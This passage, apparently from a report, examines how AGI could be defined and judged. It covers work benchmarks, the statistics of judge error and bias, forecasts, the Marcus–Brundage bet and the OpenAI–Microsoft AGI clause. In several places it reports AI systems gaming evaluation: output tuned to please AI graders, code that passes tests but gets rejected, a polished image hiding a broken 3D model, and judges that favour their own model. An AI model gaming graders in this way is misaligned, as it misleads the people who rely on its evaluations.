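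GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models do well and which typically produce text or office files. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of 3D models, video, architecture and design. It excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion lowers the scores. It also excludes tutoring, teamwork, and work that takes time to show results, such as search-engine optimisation. Both benchmarks therefore miss much of the open-ended work that depends on other people.

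Part of the early gap was due to the software around the models. According to Brand and Burnham, one of the set-ups used at the launch of the Remote Labor Index gave models an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. For the July results, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Even with these advantages, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

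Project length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models can fail at music transcription that a professional finishes quickly, yet produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

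Even among benchmarks of valuable work, the choice of tasks can change the verdict. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark meant to track the best models should not select occupations by their share of GDP. Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they released the benchmark on 2 November. It would make little sense for a definition of AGI to leave out government work because that work earns AI companies less.

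A definition that includes open-ended work has to specify the mix of tasks before anyone argues about the judges. GPT-5.5 would score about 46% if half the tasks came from each of the two older benchmarks, and about 69% if four-fifths came from GDPval and the rest from the other. Only the second score clearly counts as "most", even though the judges' verdicts on each task are the same.

### What random error does to a win rate

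Suppose a judge picks the better of two pieces of work with probability a, and makes mistakes at random. Ignoring ties, the win rate that the judges report is

$$w' = aw + (1 - a)(1 - w)$$

- w is the system's true win rate, the share of comparisons in which its work really is better.
- w′ is the apparent win rate.
- aw is the share of comparisons that the system deserved to win and did.
- (1 − a)(1 − w) is the share that it deserved to lose but won because the judge made a mistake.

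If expert judges pick the better work 75% of the time, a system whose work is truly better 90% of the time will have an apparent win rate of 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 70%. With such judges, the apparent win rate can range only from 25%, for a system whose work is always worse, to 75%, for one whose work is always better.

At a true win rate of 50%, judges wrongly take away as many wins as they wrongly award, so the system appears to win 50% whatever the value of a. As long as judges do better than a coin toss, other systems still appear on the correct side of parity. A definition that requires a system to match professionals can therefore still be used despite random error, but with these judges no system could meet a definition that requires it to be better 90% of the time.

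Using several judges helps. The table assumes that each judge is right 75% of the time and that their mistakes are independent.

| True win rate | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| 100% | 75% | 84% | 95% |

Evaluators could also correct the score by working backwards from the formula, but only if they know how reliable the judges are. An apparent win rate of 70% implies a true rate of 100% if judges are right 70% of the time, 90% if they are right 75% of the time, and 83% if they are right 80% of the time. An apparent rate of 50% implies a true rate of 50% in all three cases.

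How often judges agree gives a rough estimate of how reliable they are. If two independent judges are each right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. GDPval's agreement of 71% would fit judges who are right about 82% of the time. This estimate ignores ties and assumes that the judges don't share mistakes.

It also wrongly assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues found that judges agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The Remote Labor Index shows the same thing. If its evaluators wrongly accepted a quarter of bad work, even a useless system would score 25%, but GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Judges make most of their mistakes when two pieces of work are close in quality. The 75% ceiling therefore applies to a system that is nearly always slightly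 better than people. Judges would usually notice if a system were nearly always much better.

Random errors by judges make it more expensive to tell which of two nearly equal competitors is better, because more comparisons are needed. If judges are right 75% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52.5%. Reducing the margin of error to the size of that 2.5-point lead takes about 1,540 independent comparisons. With perfect judges, the lead would be 5 points and about 380 comparisons would be enough. On GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work, at a cost of about $86 in wages. At that price, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000.

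That is a lot for a research group but very little for a company or government that wants to know whether AGI has arrived. Judging on a larger scale is also possible. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks.

### Biases that more judges can't remove

Bias pushes verdicts in one direction, so it can move a system across the parity threshold. Suppose a system's work is better in 45% of comparisons, but in one comparison in ten the judges choose it for its polish, regardless of quality. It then appears to win 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45, or 50.5%, and passes a threshold it should have failed. Adding judges with the same preference doesn't help. Bias can also make a panel look more reliable than it is, because judges who always choose the longer report will always agree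 with each other.

GDPval gives some idea of how much presentation matters. OpenAI's researchers wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layout, avoid characters that display badly and cut unnecessary words. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct, so better content may account for some of the gain.

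Caring about presentation isn't necessarily a bias, since few clients would pay for a report covered in black squares. The problem is deciding how much presentation should count. Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval at launch and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Judges who cared less about layout might have put GPT-5 first. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether judges in either benchmark think like a paying customer or react to superficial features.

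Researchers could measure these biases by giving judges two versions of the same report with identical findings. One version might be twice as long, or have better charts, or replace "this will probably work" with "this will work". If judges are unbiased about length, the longer version should win half the time. A definition of AGI that depended on judges would need checks like this on its panel, repeated as models learned new ways to please readers.

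AI judges are faster and cheaper than human experts, but they have been less reliable in both benchmarks. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement was lower for work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers. A company that certified its model with a judge built on the same model could therefore get a biased result.

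The Center for AI Safety had a worse experience with an AI judge it built, which opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. They then tested the judge on two models they hadn't used to set the threshold.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
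|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at using 3D software.

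An AI judge that matches human verdicts on old models should not be trusted on new ones for that reason alone, because newer models produce work that looks more convincing and the judge may share their weaknesses. AI judges can help developers track progress between versions, but for a threshold in a definition of AGI, people should have the final say, at least on a random sample large enough to measure the AI judge's error.

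### What rubrics fix and what they cost

A rubric reduces disagreement by replacing one broad question with many specific ones. Two editors may disagree about whether a report is good, but they will probably agree about whether it cites its sources, answers the client's three questions and gets the totals right. A rubric also makes a disputed verdict easier to examine, because the judges have to say which points the work missed.

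Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and abandoned them. They found that work could meet a rubric's criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. A logo rubric might require a particular file format, the company's two colours and lettering that is legible on a business card. Any grader could check those criteria, but an ugly logo could meet them all. Adding "looks professional" to the rubric would rule that logo out, but judges would again disagree about taste.

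A more precise rubric makes a task more like one with clear success criteria. For example, one task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, requires the model to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The rubric lists facts the answer should contain, and an AI checks for them. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable because the points are fairly objective. But a client might value a lawyer most for noticing that the real danger came from a different law, and the rubric may not include that point.

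Choosing the weights in a rubric also takes judgement. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives a piece of work zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK. Many law firms would approve of that rule. A rubric that took off one point in twenty for the same error would give the work 95% if it had no other faults.

If every open-ended task in a definition of AGI came with a detailed rubric, the definition would in practice count only the parts of the work that somebody could specify in advance. It would still have the advantage of covering more kinds of work than a definition limited to mathematics and code. But it would be better to use rubrics to screen out work that no client would accept, such as files that don't open or reports with invented sources, and have judges assess each remaining piece as a whole.

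### Work beyond the judges' own competence

Judges can assess work they couldn't do themselves. A restaurant critic can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it, and a professional can often follow an argument they wouldn't have thought of. But this ability has limits. When judges can't tell which work is better, *a* in the formula for random error is 0.5, and the apparent win rate is 50% for every system, however good or bad.

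If expert judges can't reliably tell how good a medical research plan is, a brilliant one might look no better than an ordinary one. This matters less for a definition that asks only for human-level work, because the system would still appear to meet it. The more serious risk is that a plan with a flaw none of the judges can find would also appear to match human work. A human-level threshold can still be used when judges make ordinary random errors, but not when they are guessing.

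People can judge more kinds of work when they have more time and better tools. A panel could try out software for a month, repeat the key experiment in a research paper, or use one AI system to look for faults in another's work and then check the faults it reports. Some results, such as those of a five-year plan for a hospital, take years to appear. Evaluators could wait for them, but the system would be obsolete by then, or they could rely on experts' opinions of the plan. Employers have the same problem when they decide whether to promote a manager.

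People who favour the wider definition can point out that society already relies on expert judgement for decisions at least as important. Universities award doctorates because examiners think a thesis is good enough. Senior doctors assess trainees, and engineers review the designs of buildings. These experts can be wrong, so institutions have procedures for disagreement. A university might appoint another examiner if the first two can't agree, and a candidate can usually appeal.

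Experts already judge whether doctors should qualify and whether building designs are acceptable. This is a strong reply to the claim that a definition is useless if its verdicts depend on people, but a weaker argument that a panel could certify AGI now. Doctors qualify after years of supervised work, so a single mistake by an examiner does limited damage. Building designs must meet written codes, many of which contain measurements anyone can check. Professional bodies can also learn from decades of earlier decisions, including those that passed doctors who later harmed patients or buildings that later cracked. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, and developers replace their models every few months.

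Certification also covers much less than a judgement about AGI would. A medical licence doesn't imply that its holder can design a bridge, and the examiners can assume that someone who passes has the ordinary abilities of an adult. A panel on AGI couldn't assume that, so it would need specialists in many occupations and a way to combine their verdicts. Like METR, it should also mix unlabelled human work in with the AI's, to find out how often ordinary professionals meet the standard.

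The developer of a model shouldn't choose its judges, because it could choose people inclined to favour it. OpenAI designed GDPval, recruited its experts and reported its own models' scores on it. Its researchers were open about the method, and at launch they reported that a competitor's model had done best. But if billions of dollars depended on whether GPT-5.2 Pro's true rate was just above or just below a threshold, few of OpenAI's competitors would accept that arrangement.

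## What the choice changes in verdicts, forecasts, wagers and contracts

A definition of AGI that suits a forecaster may be useless in a contract. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) distinguishes four purposes for a definition. Researchers who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. Forecasters want a definition tied to measurable trends. Regulators who want to take precautions in time may accept some false alarms. Where contracts, laws or investments depend on AGI, someone has to reach a yes-or-no verdict that competent outsiders would share.

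How sure people should be before acting on a verdict depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that AGI has arrived, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of doing nothing when AGI really is here. On average, acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

A government deciding whether to require outside safety inspections might think that missing AGI's arrival is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then require inspections once the probability that AGI has arrived passes 10%. A company deciding whether to dismiss its staff might think a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, in which case it should wait until the probability passes 90%.

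A test with clear success criteria suits the government better than the company. In METR's studies, models often passed automatic tests with code that the projects' maintainers rejected, so such a test would usually give an early warning. It might still miss a system whose most dangerous skill was manipulating people, which is hard for a program to score. The company needs to know whether a system can do the open-ended part of its employees' jobs, and a mathematics score is weak evidence of that.

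### GPT-6 Astra under the main definitions

After Brockman and Huang made their claims, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found strong scores on some and no direct evidence on others. On Turing's conversation test, for example, it could cite only earlier GPT models. The table below makes the same comparison for the main definitions and for the ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* "Not tested" means no published result for Astra covers the whole criterion.

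| Definition or test | What the system must do | Who or what decides | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, as a necessary condition | Match people's efficiency at unfamiliar games | A program | 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, 62.7% in the Standard harness | Met with the adapter, not met in the Standard harness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten mental abilities | Answer keys and graders | None (GPT-5 scored 57%) | Not tested |
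| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Pass four listed tests as a single system | Answer keys, the state of a game, and judges | For conversation, only earlier GPT models | Not tested |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Collect rewards in every computable environment | A sum nobody can calculate | None | Not tested, and no threshold to meet |
| "Competent" AGI in "Levels of AGI" | Reach the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not specified | Scores on selected tasks | Not tested |
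| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not specified | 20.83% of projects in the Remote Labor Index | Not tested on a fair sample of work |
| The Marcus–Brundage tasks | Perform eight of ten | A panel of judges | No ruling yet | Not tested |

The table's only "met" comes from a test scored by a program, and the test's makers don't regard it as a definition of AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*).

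Some of the gaps would be much easier to fill than others. A few researchers could test Astra by hand on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. To test it against the Charter, they would need a representative sample of paid work and experts to judge the results. If the Remote Labor Index were such a sample, Astra would clearly fail, but the index leaves out most writing and teamwork.

Other work tests gave middling results. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI figures listed by the AGI Society. In July, before Astra's release, AI agents completed only about one in four assignments from working professionals on a UC Berkeley benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, partly because nobody had shown that Astra was better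 than people at most economically valuable work. That is a fair reading of the Charter, though the evidence leaves open whether Astra meets that standard.

Huang's claims show that the choice of criterion can change the verdict even when the same person is judging. Months before the release of Astra, the model he later credited with AGI, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By that estimate, AGI was still far off if it requires being able to build and run a large company.

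Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours, saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, criticises both men. It accepts that AGI is here but calls Huang's claim closer to marketing than measurement. It also points out that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

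### Newer models in November and December 2026

The models released since Astra haven't settled the matter. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing, using his own definition, which compares AI with human experts.

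Most of the failings Mollick described were in open-ended work. He asked the model to turn a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Each repair took minutes, but only after Mollick had pointed out the problem. The model also wrote an original research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Its design was clever, but it ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything.

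Mollick wasn't always sure whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault. After reading the same paper, a stricter judge might have decided that the model wasn't AGI, while one who compared it with average office workers might have decided that it was.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, shows the same division more sharply. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are impressions from one experienced user and the people he quotes, not measurements. But if he is right, the model would fare better under a definition based on clear criteria than it does with its users.

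### A framework for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones's paper, published in June 2026, tries to make such disputes easier to decide by marking the definitions instead of the AI systems. He gives each type of definition a high, partial or low mark on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test
- whether it requires breadth across different fields
- whether it makes clear if the system must act autonomously
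- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, whether anyone can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the rule.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
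| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency, as in the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He then examined a common argument: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definition in the top row could support that conclusion, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. "Levels of AGI" rated the systems only as "Emerging". They also fell short of the definitions based on ten abilities and on learning efficiency. The Charter's definition couldn't settle the question without evidence that AI could replace workers on a large scale.

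He thinks the argument is persuasive because it combines an easy test with a demanding comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that adult's whole range of abilities. Someone who picks only the tasks AI is good at can still say it matches a well-educated adult, without requiring it to match the whole range.

His evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and one of the verdicts may be out of date. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored 24%, which was enough to reject the claim under a definition based on learning efficiency. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that rejection much harder to defend.

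Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and awarded the marks, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether others would award the same marks. The marks favour clear success criteria partly because he designed the framework for reaching public verdicts. A definition can score badly for that purpose and still describe what people mean by AGI. The Charter's middling marks are therefore a much stronger reason to make its wording more precise than to leave management and strategy out of it.

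### Forecasts under different definitions

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Metaculus dates in the table come from a copy of its question list dated 26 July 2026. The panel dates come from an April and May 2026 survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events. The last two rows come from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, as Aguilera Briones reports it.

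| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | One system passes the four easier tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | One system passes the four harder tests | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
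| AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Machines could fully automate all occupations | 2116 |

The condition "before 2100" makes the panel's dates look earlier than they are. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. An expert who gave that estimate and put half of that 80% before 2050 would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050.

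The 18 years between the harder Metaculus question's date and the expert panel's can't be attributed to the difference between clear criteria and judgement alone, because the panel's definition is also far harder to meet. It requires AI to beat a top professional in every occupation it covers, whereas the Metaculus question requires success on four tests. If a system had an independent 99% chance of reaching the required standard in each of 300 occupations, its chance of reaching it in all of them would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), even with perfect scoring. The harder Metaculus question also includes assembling a model car, so some of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus questions may reflect expectations about robotics.

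The forecasters differ too. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some of the panel's later dates may therefore reflect a tendency to underestimate progress.

Researchers could isolate the effect of scoring by giving the same forecasters one list of tasks and asking both when AI will pass the automatic tests and when experts will accept its work. For small code repairs, METR's results would imply a gap of about 16 months if time horizons doubled every six months. That is far less than 18 years, though the gap for running a department could be much longer.

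The two dates from AI Impacts are stranger. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, yet the same survey puts the two dates 69 years apart. Perhaps researchers took "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work, and "occupation" to include colleagues, responsibility and changing plans. If so, their answers support the view that a list of separate tasks misses much of what people do at work. Or the gap may show only that wording affects people's answers when they predict something this remote. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and neither question specified who would judge success. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for AGI should also mention 2116.

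### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published their bet. If AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The systems can be adapted to each task at a reasonable cost, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

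The table sorts the tasks roughly by how much judgement it would take to decide them.

| Task | What can be checked | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | A proof checker tests each step, and the system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20 | Whether each formal statement matches the original |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Whether it completes levels and puzzles | What counts as mastering the basics |
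| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out | Whether the program is what the user wanted |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is cogent and persuasive |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether the facts have reliable sources | Whether they are as good as the New York Times's |
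| Follow a new film | Characters and events | Motives, and when to laugh |
| Understand a new novel | Characters and events | Meanings beyond the literal text |
| Make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery | Whether the experiments can be repeated | Whether it changes the field |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Almost nothing | Their quality |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Facts in the non-fiction | Their quality |

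Programs could do most of the checking for only the first three tasks, so AI can't reach the eight Brundage needs without the judges' approval on at least five others. If the judges reject all of the last three, Brundage loses even if AI does the other seven perfectly.

Suppose AI is certain to pass those seven, and the judges have a probability q of accepting each of the last three, independently. Brundage's chance of winning is then

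$$1 - (1 - q)^3$$

A strict panel with a q of 10% gives him a 27% chance, and a generous one with a q of 50% gives him 88%. At the bet's stakes, he needs at least a 91% chance (20,000/22,000) to break even on average, which requires a q of about 55%. (Both men have pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result mainly decides who picks the charities.) The formula probably overstates his chances, because the judges' decisions wouldn't be independent. A panel that thinks no machine-written novel deserves a Pulitzer will probably take a similar view of screenplays. If the panel always accepted all three works or rejected all three, a q of 50% would give him only a 50% chance.

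The rule for proofs is easier to apply but strict in a different way, because a system that converts each paper correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. For the other tasks, the published terms let the judges decide how often the AI must succeed. One reader of Marcus and Brundage warned that this invites cherry-picking, since a system might produce one excellent legal brief among many bad ones. Another suggested mixing an AI's book with award-winning ones and asking people which a machine wrote. That would hide the author from the judges, but a book that convincingly imitates a prize-winning novel may not be a great one.

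Marcus and Brundage gave the panel broad discretion to consult other people and take months over its decisions. They agreed to choose the judges jointly, which makes it harder for either side to pick a friendly panel. Discretion is useful when a question has no agreed answer, because an answer key would have to mark one as correct. When a reader brought up films whose endings even careful viewers dispute, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer that weighed both sides, though he isn't a judge.

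The bet is still open. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, at Astra's launch, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, so this was his opinion and not a ruling by the panel. Long before Astra, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

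AI may be closest to succeeding at converting proofs, since it has already produced several large proofs in Lean. But the task covers arbitrary published proofs from different areas of mathematics, and *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* warns that some of the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI obtained with Astra may not prove what they are supposed to.

If Brundage loses because of the last three tasks, that won't prove AGI hasn't arrived. Very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and an AI that did the other seven tasks might well meet a definition based on what ordinary adults or typical professionals can do.

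### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, valuable rights in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with the July 2019 partnership, in which OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The public definition of AGI came from OpenAI's Charter, which doesn't define "outperform" or "most". According to Aguilera Briones, public reports indicate that OpenAI made the initial decision on whether AGI had arrived. The open-ended criterion therefore left that decision to a company that could gain from declaring AGI.

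The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a profit threshold for AGI. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This made commercial sense, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay investors what they had been promised. But the threshold was a poor measure of general intelligence, since a narrow system that was very good at selling advertisements might meet it.

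The $100 billion test was also open to dispute, because it depended on a system's ability to generate profits, not on profits already made. If a system had earned $10 billion in its first year, OpenAI could have argued that it would reach $100 billion within a decade, and Microsoft could have replied that rivals would soon undercut it. Counting only profits already made would have prevented this dispute, but the verdict might then have come years after the system could do the work.

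In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft didn't announce who would serve on the panel or what definition they would apply. The panel could have considered open-ended work that a profit figure doesn't measure, but neither company could be sure how its members would vote.

The companies also reduced what Microsoft could lose from a verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A positive verdict in October 2026 would therefore have ended Microsoft's access to those methods a little over four years early, and the same verdict in October 2030 about two months early. The panel's decision would still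 have mattered, because Microsoft's exclusive rights depended on AGI.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it hadn't changed. Two months later they agreed to new terms. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can now sell all its services through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was dead.

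A date is the clearest criterion, but it doesn't measure anything about AI. The companies haven't explained why they made the change, and they may have just traded one commercial right for another. The panel never had to rule, so its removal isn't evidence that expert judgement fails when money depends on it. But two companies with excellent lawyers did revise an AGI trigger several times and end up with terms that don't need one. A government that wrote AGI into a law would have a harder time, because it couldn't settle a disputed case by renegotiating with one partner.

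When a reporter at Astra's launch asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, which would have had no agreed way to weigh a near-perfect score on a set of games against a much lower score on freelance projects.
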